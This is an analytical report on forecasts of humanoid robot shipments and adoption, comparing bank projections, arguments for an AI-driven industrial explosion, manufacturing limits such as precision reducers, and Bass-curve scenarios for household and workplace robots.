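RBC Capital Markets, another investment bank, projects a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). An addressable market is the most that customers could spend if every suitable buyer bought. It is closer to an estimate of m in the Bass model than to a sales forecast, and headline writers often confuse the two.

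Both kinds of firm benefit when clients believe a market will be large, but that does not prove their forecasts are too high. Morgan Stanley, for example, sells to investors, but its first two forecasts for 2026 were too low.

Recent revisions show that forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on the latest sales. In June, Morgan Stanley raised its 2030 forecast for China from 262,000 robots by a factor of 1.7, having just raised its 2026 forecast by a factor of 1.8. The bank therefore expects slightly slower growth after 2026 than it did before, and the whole increase comes from the higher starting point. If sales to theme parks slump next year, the same method would lower the 2030 forecast just as quickly, although those sales have little to do with factory demand for robots.

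The starting point of Berg Insight's forecast is uncertain. In September 2026 it put shipments for that year at 16,000, but every other firm's count for the first six months alone was higher. Berg Insight may leave out small robots, since its revenue figure implies an average price of about $56,000. Or the 16,000 may be for 2025, since growing from 16,000 to 26 million at the 63.7% a year it quotes would take 15 years, which fits 2025 to 2040 but not 2026 to 2040.

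Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoid robots. If each lasts ten years, keeping that many in use takes production of 300 million a year. Reaching that rate from 1.2 million in 2030 would require growth of about 20% a year for three decades, far slower than the industry is growing now. The assumed market size, about twice the number of cars in the world today, is more questionable. Forecasters can't estimate it from early sales, for the reasons Baek and colleagues gave.

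Most of the difference between the two largest forecasts is in the number of household robots. Morgan Stanley expects roughly 90% of its billion robots to work in industry and commerce, which leaves about 100 million for households. Bank of America puts 62% of its 3 billion in homes, or nearly 1.9 billion. Their workplace figures are close, at about 0.9 billion and 1.1 billion, especially given that the forecasts are for dates ten years apart.

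Neither bank expects households to be the first to adopt humanoids, and Lichtenberg places household adoption in the 2040s. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

### Rodney Brooks's objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, thinks that people who make forecasts like these misunderstand how hard the work is. In September 2025 he called Musk's vision of robots in the home "pure fantasy thinking".

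In an essay that month, Brooks argued mainly against the hope, shared by several companies, that robots could learn to use their hands from videos of people at work. He thought more video would not produce dexterity because it doesn't record touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel when an object starts to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly. Brooks points out that computers learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent decades on good ways to record sound and pictures, and nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

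Brooks also considers it dangerous to be near full-size walking robots, and advises people to stay three metres away. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly moving heavy limbs, and a fall is much worse if the robot is large. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy. The good safety record of a child-sized robot at a theme park is therefore weak evidence that an adult-sized one would be safe in a kitchen.

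Supporters of humanoids can partly answer the objection about touch. Tesla plans to train robots on human data first, then have them practise in simulation and the real world, which can teach them things that video leaves out. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this, according to 易. Touch-sensitive hands like Neo's could also help. We don't yet know whether practice at this scale will be enough, and Tesla's continuing trouble with hands suggests that Brooks identified the right problem.

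Bank of America's analysts argue that humanoids can be worth buying before they fully match people. An employer who can't find staff might accept a slow robot that works every day. This is a good argument for simple jobs such as moving boxes, but a weaker one for homes, where a robot that drops plates creates work for its owner.

Lichtenberg replies that objections to today's robots don't invalidate a 35-year projection. This is true, since engineers may well solve the problem of touch before 2060. But by the same reasoning, no result in the next few years could count against the projection, so investors should give it little weight when deciding what to build now.

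Brooks and the forecasters disagree less about the shape of the robots than it seems. Brooks predicts that successful robots will have wheels and won't look human, but that people will still call them humanoids. IDC already counts wheeled models as humanoids and expects them to grow fastest, at about 120% a year. Brooks has a business interest in this prediction because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the G2 in the Nanchang factory also has wheels. Brooks's prediction about design and the banks' forecasts of numbers could both be right if most humanoids end up on wheels.

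## Whether robot production could grow faster than past products did

Forecasts based on refrigerators, phones or industrial robots assume that households and firms would decide to buy general-purpose robots gradually. Some researchers think that demand for a capable enough robot would be more like demand for labour. Employers already pay for physical work, so if a robot did the same work for much less, they would want as many as makers could build. Adoption would then depend on the supply of factories and parts, and a Bass curve fitted to an earlier product would be little help in predicting it.

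### Hiring a machine

Binder (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and did as much each hour as a $30-an-hour worker would do $720 worth of work a day and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder concludes that such robots would spread more like skilled workers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains.

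The history of industrial robots doesn't contradict this, since Mansfield's model of imitation between firms also implies that a robot that paid for itself in six weeks would spread very fast. The remaining dispute is whether robots will pay for themselves that quickly.

If the same robot works one 40-hour shift a week, it pays for itself in 25 weeks. If it also works at half a person's speed, it takes almost a year, and if installation also costs as much as the robot, almost two years. American factories in the 1980s wanted robot arms to pay for themselves in about two years. Binder's case depends on AI good enough to keep a robot doing useful work day and night with little engineering around it.

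Demand that exceeded supply would also raise prices. A robot that did $260,000 worth of work a year would not sell for $30,000 while robots were scarce. High profits would help makers build factories, but households would have trouble competing for robots, because ten hours of housework a week at $15 an hour is worth only $7,800 a year.

### A billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated how cheap and how numerous humanoid robots could become if they could do many physical jobs. He started from a price of about $100,000 each and output of perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. If humanoids did the same, ten doublings would take output to about ten million a year and the cost to about $10,000 each.

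A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay difficult to make.

The table shows these prices as hourly costs, using Todd's assumptions that a robot works day and night for three years and that maintenance each year costs a third of the robot's price. The first column shows the hourly cost at the starting price, calculated the same way.

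| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $17.63 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

Todd expects the cost of running the AI to fall threefold every year, which would make it about 700 times cheaper, and so almost free, after six years.

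The 20% figure is uncertain. Todd gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries, and over ten doublings those rates would bring a $100,000 robot down to $60,000 or $600. Japanese industrial robots became 9.6% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production in the early 1980s, which would give about $36,000. Even at that price, a robot would cost less than $3 an hour if it worked all the time, so employers would still have a reason to buy robots if prices fell more slowly.

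The assumption about working hours matters more. A home robot might do ten hours of chores a week. At that rate, a $10,000 robot that lasted three years would cost $6.40 an hour before maintenance. Its hourly cost would compare much more favorably with wages in a warehouse that runs three shifts.

At these costs, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. To estimate whether factories could build that many, he compares robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. If car factories could make half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

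Weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort, though, because a humanoid packs many small, precise joints into its 80 kg. Floor space gives a very different answer. Denain and Rivière, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility could eventually make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars. On those figures, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure, and no cars. (The Agility estimate may itself be generous, since the plant now makes at most 500 robots a year and the estimate assumes about 6,000.)

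Todd acknowledges that growth would probably be much slower without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually, or 44 years if it grew 30% a year, a pace that Todd says many large companies have sustained. Starting from the roughly 54,000 humanoids that makers are on course to ship in 2026, doubling annually would take about 14 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history, partly by using the first robots to build more factories.

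### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) examines that last possibility in more detail. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the paper as a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch through a phone camera, advise each worker and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times as well run and twice as many people in manual jobs. Robots then gradually take over manual work, including making robots. Eventually, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

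The middle stage matters most for robot numbers, and Forethought estimates its initial speed in two ways. One starts from the fact that American manufacturing output in 2022 was worth about half as much as the sector's buildings and equipment. At that rate, if the sector made only new factories and machines, it would double its buildings and equipment in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

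The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for another in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built quickly, then lowers it to about a year to account for free AI labour. Elsewhere, the same note puts the first doublings at "a few years".

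Growth would then speed up. If the cost of making robots halves, the number of robots grows twice as fast. Forethought expects each halving to take one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose each halving takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The number of robots rises 512-fold in just over five years, compared with about 38-fold at a constant growth rate.

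Binder estimates a similar starting speed using official American tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. The change would start slowly because today's economy makes few robots and machine tools. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double, and robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

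These calculations assume that AI and machines can already do every job in the production chain. While some work still needs people, the first robots would add little to the workforce. China's reported density of industrial robots implies that its factories employ about 120 million people. A million humanoids, each doing the work of three people by working day and night, would add the equivalent of 2.5% to that workforce. Robots could not speed up their own production much until there were tens of millions of them, and people would have to build most of those.

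Rapid industrial growth might not require many humanoids. *Toward deep automation* warns against picturing large numbers of robots building more robots, and Binder expects factory robot arms, cranes and self-driving excavators to do much of the work. Physical output could therefore grow rapidly while the number of general-purpose robots stayed far below the banks' forecasts.

Forethought's evidence for its upper limit on speed is even weaker. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and infers that machines might eventually do the same. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this sort of comparison weak evidence, and says that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular machines are to develop.

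### What factories could deliver by 2030

Denain and Rivière ask how fast ordinary engineers and factory workers could expand robot production without help from superintelligence or robots that build robots. They estimate 2025 output and recent output growth for five kinds of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
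| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, makers would build about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt it will grow that fast, because the trend starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers use those for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

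Six cases in which war transformed demand for a product illustrate what a sudden rise in demand might do to output. The table shows the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after the change in demand.

| Product | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
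| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. This range leaves out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones, which are the only robots on the list and sped up least.

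They then apply the range to humanoids, assuming that growth first slows to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A jump in demand would raise the yearly factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, and three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks and pay whatever it cost. Robot makers would have to persuade investors to fund them, although the profits might be large enough to make this easy. The jump in demand also contributes less to the method's forecast than it seems to. Without it, doubling every nine months would still raise output from 200,000 to 3.2 million by the end of 2030.

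Building new factories would take up part of the three years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China if money is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories of the size Tesla builds, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. An industry the size of car making could manage that.

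Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the sets of gears between a motor and a joint that turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. The next limits are torque sensors and precise position encoders, with enough made for 1.25 million robots. Cameras and batteries are plentiful.

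If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its 2026 level, it would reach 500,000 a year in about 19 months, so reducer makers would have to expand soon even without a jump in demand. Denain and Rivière expect them to quadruple output by 2030 on current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible if demand surges, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision needed for computer chips. But the typical robot they assume has simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

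Denain and Rivière lower their estimate after allowing for factories and parts. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, they consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 1.2 million in 2030 and IDC just over 750,000, so makers could probably build more robots than either firm expects them to sell.

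These figures make Todd's billion robots in five years look very unlikely without help from much more advanced AI. Makers would have to increase output a hundredfold in two years, from ten million robots a year at the end of 2030. If output grew as fast as American fighter plane production did in wartime, that increase would take four and a half years.

### Able robots and slow buyers

All these estimates assume that robots become able to do most manual work, and none predicts when that will happen. Denain and Rivière chose the end of 2027 only to make the timing concrete. Fewer than a fifth of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses.

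Production could grow quickly if robots mainly lack better software, because makers could keep building the same model and update the robots already in use. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* leans towards the view that weak AI has held robots back more than weak bodies, as it did with self-driving cars. If hands are the main problem, makers would have to redesign the robot and wait for suppliers to produce new parts, and a factory built for the old design might be of little use.

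*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on the same subject as Binder's article, argues that robots mostly don't need human-like hands. According to the essays, more than half of the work in the jobs that a self-expanding industrial economy would need, such as machining and construction, could be done remotely or would disappear, and only a third requires movement and manual skill. People with split-hook artificial arms, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, manage to farm and weld.

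This is a reasonable answer to Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, but it makes the case depend even more on AI, because those people use human judgement to make up for a crude hand. It is also little evidence about homes, since the jobs it covers leave out cleaning and care. Some industrial handwork is still difficult for machines too. No machine can lay out a car's bundle of wires from end to end, and 18% of the manual work is in installation, maintenance and repair jobs, where the problem is often different each time.

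Binder replies that a few tasks that robots couldn't do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would be true if the workers could learn the remaining task quickly, but training them could take years if the task were repairing high-voltage equipment.

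Buyers could also be slow to adopt even good robots. Brooks warns in *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* that requiring customers to change their buildings or equipment in advance ruins their return on investment and makes the decision to buy harder. In many early factory installations, integration cost more than the robot. An employer can hire a temporary worker for a week, whereas buying a robot means committing money for years, so the comparison with labour would hold best for robots rented by the hour.

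Todd expects institutions to demand better-than-human performance in some jobs, as regulators do with driverless cars, and thinks a public backlash could keep robots out of others. Robotaxis show how slow adoption can be, since Waymo had only 4,000 cars six years after opening its driverless service to the public.

Binder thinks regulation and slow adoption would delay the expansion but not stop it, because places that allowed robots would grow rich and others would follow. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This may be right for the long run, but such a delay matters a lot when forecasting the number of robots in a particular year. If robot numbers double annually, a three-year delay leaves an eighth as many robots in that year.

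### Forecasts of AI were too low

Many people badly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to dismiss faster growth in robot production as implausible. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

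Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

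The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that forecasters, especially superforecasters, had underestimated language models' test scores. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts seem to be much more accurate a year ahead than over longer periods, when growth has more time to compound.

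Todd blames some of his errors on uncertainty about whether a recent burst of progress would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Denain and Rivière make a similar compromise when they assume that humanoid growth will slow. If growth doesn't slow and suppliers can keep up, output would rise from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to nearly 13 million a year by the end of 2030.

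That proviso is the main reason not to apply Todd's results directly to robots. A developer can release a better model to millions of users in a day, but a better robot needs new parts, a production line and a buyer for each unit. Todd found that AI company leaders' six-month predictions usually came true within six to 18 months. Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's humanoids and robotaxis were much less accurate.

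Analysts underestimated humanoid shipments in 2026, as others underestimated AI. But they were too optimistic about how soon the robots would do factory work, which matters more to the argument that employers will buy robots as they hire labour. Todd found the same gap between ability and use in AI. Models improved much faster than most forecasters expected, but AI has had little effect on GDP and employment so far, as they predicted.

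## What the histories imply for household and workplace robots

Most humanoids on sale in late 2026 entertain, greet visitors or do one or two jobs, so buyers must weigh a high price against a modest amount of useful work. Buyers of early washing machines and robot arms faced the same choice, and the histories of those machines suggest how quickly robot sales could grow. A robot that an employer could hire like a worker might spread faster than any earlier machine. Forecasts based on these histories vary widely, mainly because nobody knows how many people will ever want a robot or when robots will be good enough for sales to grow quickly.

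### The cases side by side

Prices from different decades are easier to compare in hours of work. *Time Well Spent* (1997), an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, divided each product's price by the average hourly wage of a factory worker at the time. Since *Will It Ever Fly?* gives only average times to takeoff, the table shows how long each product took to reach a tenth of American homes. Blank cells mean there is no early forecast to compare.

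| Product | Early price in hours of work | Years from launch to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | What it needed | Early forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 553 (1911) | 12 | 19 | Mains electricity | |
| Refrigerator | 3,162 (1916) | 18 | 10 | Mains electricity | |
| Dishwasher | 463 (1913) | about 50 | about 35 | Electricity, plumbing | |
| Colour television | 562 (1954) | 12 | 6 | Colour programmes | Far too high |
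| Microwave oven | 176 (1967) | 24 | 7 | A socket | |
| Video recorder | 365 (1972) | 13 | 2 | A television | |
| Personal computer | 435 (1984) | 8 | 15 | Software | |
| Mobile phone | 456 (1984) | 12 | 8 | Radio masts | Far too low |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | about 12 (2002) | under 20 | not reached | A socket | About right |
| Industrial robot | about 13,600 (1982) | almost 60 | not reached | Fittings, guards, programming | Too high |

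The phone figures count subscriptions per 100 people. The industrial robot figures count American factories, and the price includes installation.

The dates for video recorders come from *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), and some of them are approximate readings from a chart. The same source reports that washing machines took 34 years, starting in 1930, to go from a tenth of homes to half. But the World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century’s most disruptive technologies* (2015) says about a third of households had a washer or a vacuum cleaner in the 1920s. The surveys and trade counts behind the 19-year figure fall between these two accounts.

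At $30 an hour, the wage in Binder's example, a $20,000 Neo costs about 670 hours of work. That is somewhat more than the first colour televisions and washing machines cost, and about a fifth of what the first refrigerator cost. Neo's launch price is therefore within the range of launch prices for products that later became common.

Most of these products were much cheaper by the time they reached ordinary homes. A colour television cost 174 hours of work in 1971, around the time half of homes had one. A microwave cost 97 hours in 1975 and a video recorder 54 hours in 1984, shortly before each reached a tenth of homes. At $30 an hour, these prices come to about $5,200, $2,900 and $1,600, close to the $1,000 to $5,000 that most people in Altman Solon's survey had in mind for a home robot.

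A low price is neither necessary nor sufficient for wide adoption, though. In 1958, about nine in ten homes had a refrigerator, even though one still cost 333 hours of work, the equivalent of $10,000. In 1997, a dishwasher cost only 28 hours of work, yet half of homes still had none. Families will pay a lot for a machine they use every day, and many will do without a cheap one that saves them little trouble.

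Some of the early forecasts were too high and others too low, so there is no standard correction to apply to a robot forecast. Forecasters of household robots could expect too much too soon, as RCA did, or picture too limited a product, as AT&T's forecasters did.

### Three curves for household robots

Three Bass curves show how much the choice of p and q matters. The percentages are shares of eventual buyers, so if only a tenth of homes will ever buy a product, it reaches 100% when a tenth of homes have it.

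| Curve | p | q | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.002 | 0.3 | 2% | 11% | 38% | 7.1 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.38 | 33% | 81% | 97% | 4.3 |
| Fast | 0.002 | 0.9 | 17% | 95% | over 99% | 2.4 |

The average curve is ahead of the fast one for the first seven years because its p is 15 times as high. The fast curve has much stronger imitation and overtakes the average curve when both are at 55%.

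Even the slow curve is not especially slow. It goes from a tenth of eventual buyers to half in about seven years, as the microwave did with American homes. Matching the washing machine's 19 years would take a q of only about 0.107. With p still at 0.002, fewer than 4% of eventual buyers would then have a robot after ten years. The curve that Souyris and colleagues fitted to home solar installations in Austin was also slower, with a p of 0.002 and a q of 0.19 when converted to annual values. (That curve forecast later installations poorly, however.)

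Maier and Scherer summarised published estimates for many past products, which provides a check on all three curves. The middle of their distribution is a p of about 0.003 and a q of about 0.25. That curve reaches 3% of eventual buyers after five years and 12% after ten, almost the same as the slow curve. Only a few per cent of products have a p as high as 0.03, and hardly any have a q of 0.9.

The slow curve is therefore the best starting point for a household robot. *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* supports this choice, since it found that appliances for housework spread more slowly than those for entertainment. A forecaster who thinks robots will spread like the electronics launched after 1995 could use a q of 0.65. With a p of 0.002, 7% of eventual buyers would then have a robot after five years and 68% after ten.

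The average curve is hard to believe for a large market, because makers could not build enough robots. If 80% of America's 134 million households eventually bought a robot, 3.8 million would buy in the first year on this curve, but makers worldwide are on course to ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026.

### Market size and the start date

A Bass curve should start in the year when sales begin to grow steadily, which may be long after the first sale. Forecasters disagree about when this will happen for household robots. 1X hopes to make them at a rate of 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts that general-purpose home robots will need about another decade of technical progress. The next table shows the share of eventual buyers who would own a robot in 2040 for three start dates.

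| Growth starts | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19% | 91% | 99% |
| 2032 | 6% | 65% | 75% |
| 2036 | 2% | 23% | 7% |

Delaying the start of growth from 2028 to 2036 divides both the slow and the fast forecasts for 2040 by about 13. With a 2036 start, the fast forecast for 2040 is only about five times the slow one. A forecaster might therefore do better to study when robots will be ready than to refine q.

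The start of an adoption curve can be hard to identify even afterwards. Maier and Scherer found that ownership of battery electric cars in Germany grew very slowly until about the middle of 2020, then sped up around the time the government raised its subsidy. They started their curve in July 2020, when Germans already privately owned 89,019 of these cars. Household robots could have a similar false start if enthusiasts buy the first few tens of thousands and other people wait for a better model.

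Market size matters just as much. After ten years, a market of 80% of American homes on the slow curve would have 12.3 million owners, and a market of 10% of homes on the fast curve would have 12.7 million. The larger market would still have most of its growth ahead of it, while the smaller one would be nearly full.

Morgan Stanley's household forecast could describe either kind of market. The bank expects about 10% of American households to own a humanoid by 2050, for a total of 15 million robots. Ownership would range from 3% of households earning $50,000 to $75,000 to 33% of those earning over $200,000. The bank assumes that the price in rich countries will fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. Neo already costs less than half the 2050 price, but only about 5% of people in Altman Solon's survey would pay even $10,000, so Morgan Stanley must expect robots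 that are far more useful than the ones people now imagine.

The average post-war product took off at 1.7% penetration. If that means 1.7% of all American homes, household robots would take off at about 2.3 million homes, over 40 times the number of humanoids makers will ship worldwide in 2026. But if it means 1.7% of eventual buyers, and only a tenth of homes will ever buy one, they would take off at about 230,000 homes.

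### Ranges for American homes

Suppose sales start to grow steadily in 2030. For each of three possible market sizes, the next table gives a lower figure from the slow curve and an upper figure from the fast curve. The first market size is the share of people in Altman Solon's survey who would pay at least $10,000, and the second is the share who would pay more than $5,000. The third is close to the share of homes with a washing machine.

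| Ability and price in 2030 | Eventual buyers | Homes with a robot in 2035 | Homes with a robot in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several chores with regular human help, $10,000 or more | 5% of homes | 0.15 to 1.1 million | 0.8 to 6.4 million |
| Several chores unattended, about $5,000 | 31% | 0.9 to 6.9 million | 4.7 to 39 million |
| Most housework unattended, about $2,000 | 80% | 2.4 to 18 million | 12 to 102 million |

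Nothing on sale in late 2026 fits the second or third row. Neo roughly fits the first, though it costs twice the price listed there and often needs an operator. If robots improve only gradually, a few hundred thousand American homes with robots in 2035 seems a sensible central estimate. If growth starts in 2036 instead, the first row gives only 100,000 to 500,000 homes in 2040.

Household robots could also fail as Jibo and Pepper did, so the lower limit for adoption is close to zero. A forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance of failure should cut the average forecast by a third and also state the chance of failure separately, because the average describes neither success nor failure.

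The upper figures in the third row may also be out of reach because manufacturers can't build enough robots. On the fast curve, American homes alone would buy about 24 million in the peak year, and employers would probably be competing for the same robots.

Forecasts for products that barely exist normally have very wide ranges. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimated how many AI systems with mind-like traits, including some robots, people will use. He predicted adoption separately for each kind of use, but his 95% range still covered several orders of magnitude.

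### Robots at work

In the first half of 2026, 37% of humanoids went to factories, warehouses and jobs guiding the public. If that share held all year, about 20,000 humanoids would go to these uses. How fast this number grows depends on whether employers treat the robots as equipment or as labour.

The industrial robot is the best guide for equipment. The number in use in the United States grew by about 22% a year from 1980 to 1991. In Japan it grew by about 34% a year from 1974 to 1994, although changes in what counted as a robot may account for some of Japan's growth. The first two rows of the next table apply these growth rates to yearly shipments and assume that each robot lasts ten years.

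The last row assumes that employers want every robot that makers can build. Denain and Rivière estimated that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, makers could be producing 1.5 million to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If production grew to those levels from 200,000 a year at a constant percentage rate, makers would deliver about 2 to 7.5 million robots over the three years. The 2035 figure assumes that production then stays level and that each robot lasts five years.

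| Growth | At work worldwide, end of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Like American industrial robots, 22% a year | 155,000 | 570,000 |
| Like Japanese industrial robots, 34% a year | 195,000 | 1 million |
| Limited only by production | 2 to 7.5 million | 7.5 to 50 million |

If demand jumped three years later, the last figure would fall to about 5 to 28 million.

The first two rows would mean a sharp slowdown, because humanoid shipments more than tripled in 2026. American robot makers had such a slowdown after 1985, and humanoid makers could have one if theme parks and laboratories stop buying before factories start. The last row would require robots that pay for themselves within months, which in most jobs means working day and night. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) describes current humanoids as too fragile for that, and says repairs are expensive and the savings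 on labour uncertain. The bank has one of the highest long-run forecasts, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

Bain's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) predicts that large-scale use will start in industry, then spread to commercial services such as cleaning and hospitality, and finally reach homes, all within about a decade. Bain expects steady growth until 2030 and a rapid rise afterwards. It cites market projections for 2035 that range from $38 billion to over $200 billion. At $20,000 a robot, those amounts would buy between 1.9 million and 10 million robots a year. This range lies between the equipment forecasts and the top of the production-limited range, and it seems reasonable if robots become reliable around 2030.

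How long robots last has little effect on the number in use while production is growing quickly. Bank of America expects yearly shipments to rise from 1.2 million in 2030 to 10 million in 2035. If robots last three years, about 21.5 million would be in use at the end of 2035. If they last ten years, there would be 28.9 million, only a third more, because most of the robots would be new. If production then stayed at 10 million a year, the number in use would eventually reach 30 million with a three-year life and 100 million with a ten-year life.

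A robot's working life may also depend more on hours than on years. Todd assumes that a robot lasts for three years of non-stop work, or about 26,000 hours. In a workshop with a single shift, it would take 13 years to work that long. If one country ran its robots non-stop and another ran them for a single shift, both could therefore buy the same number each year and get the same amount of work from them, but the second would have about four times as many in use.

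### The growth that long-run forecasts need

Counterpoint's figures put humanoid shipments for 2025 and 2026 combined at about 70,000. About 100,000 could be in use at the end of 2026, allowing for older robots and for small makers that Counterpoint may have missed. The table shows how fast that number would have to grow to meet published forecasts, with three historical cases for comparison. The 13 million figure is Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2035, as reported in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*.

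| Forecast or precedent | Increase | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 13 million robots in 2035 | 130-fold | 9 | 72% |
| Bank of America, 300 million in 2040 | 3,000-fold | 14 | 77% |
| Citi, 648 million in 2050 | 6,480-fold | 24 | 44% |
| Morgan Stanley, 1 billion in 2050 | 10,000-fold | 24 | 47% |
| Bank of America, 3 billion in 2060 | 30,000-fold | 34 | 35% |
| American mobile phone subscriptions, end of 1984 to end of 2000 | 1,200-fold | 16 | 56% |
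| Japanese industrial robots, 1974 to 1994 | 370-fold | 20 | 34% |
| Industrial robots worldwide, 1999 to 2025 | 7-fold | 26 | 7.6% |

The starting number has little effect on the growth rate needed to reach 3 billion humanoids by 2060. If only 70,000 are in use, the required rate is 37% a year instead of 35%.

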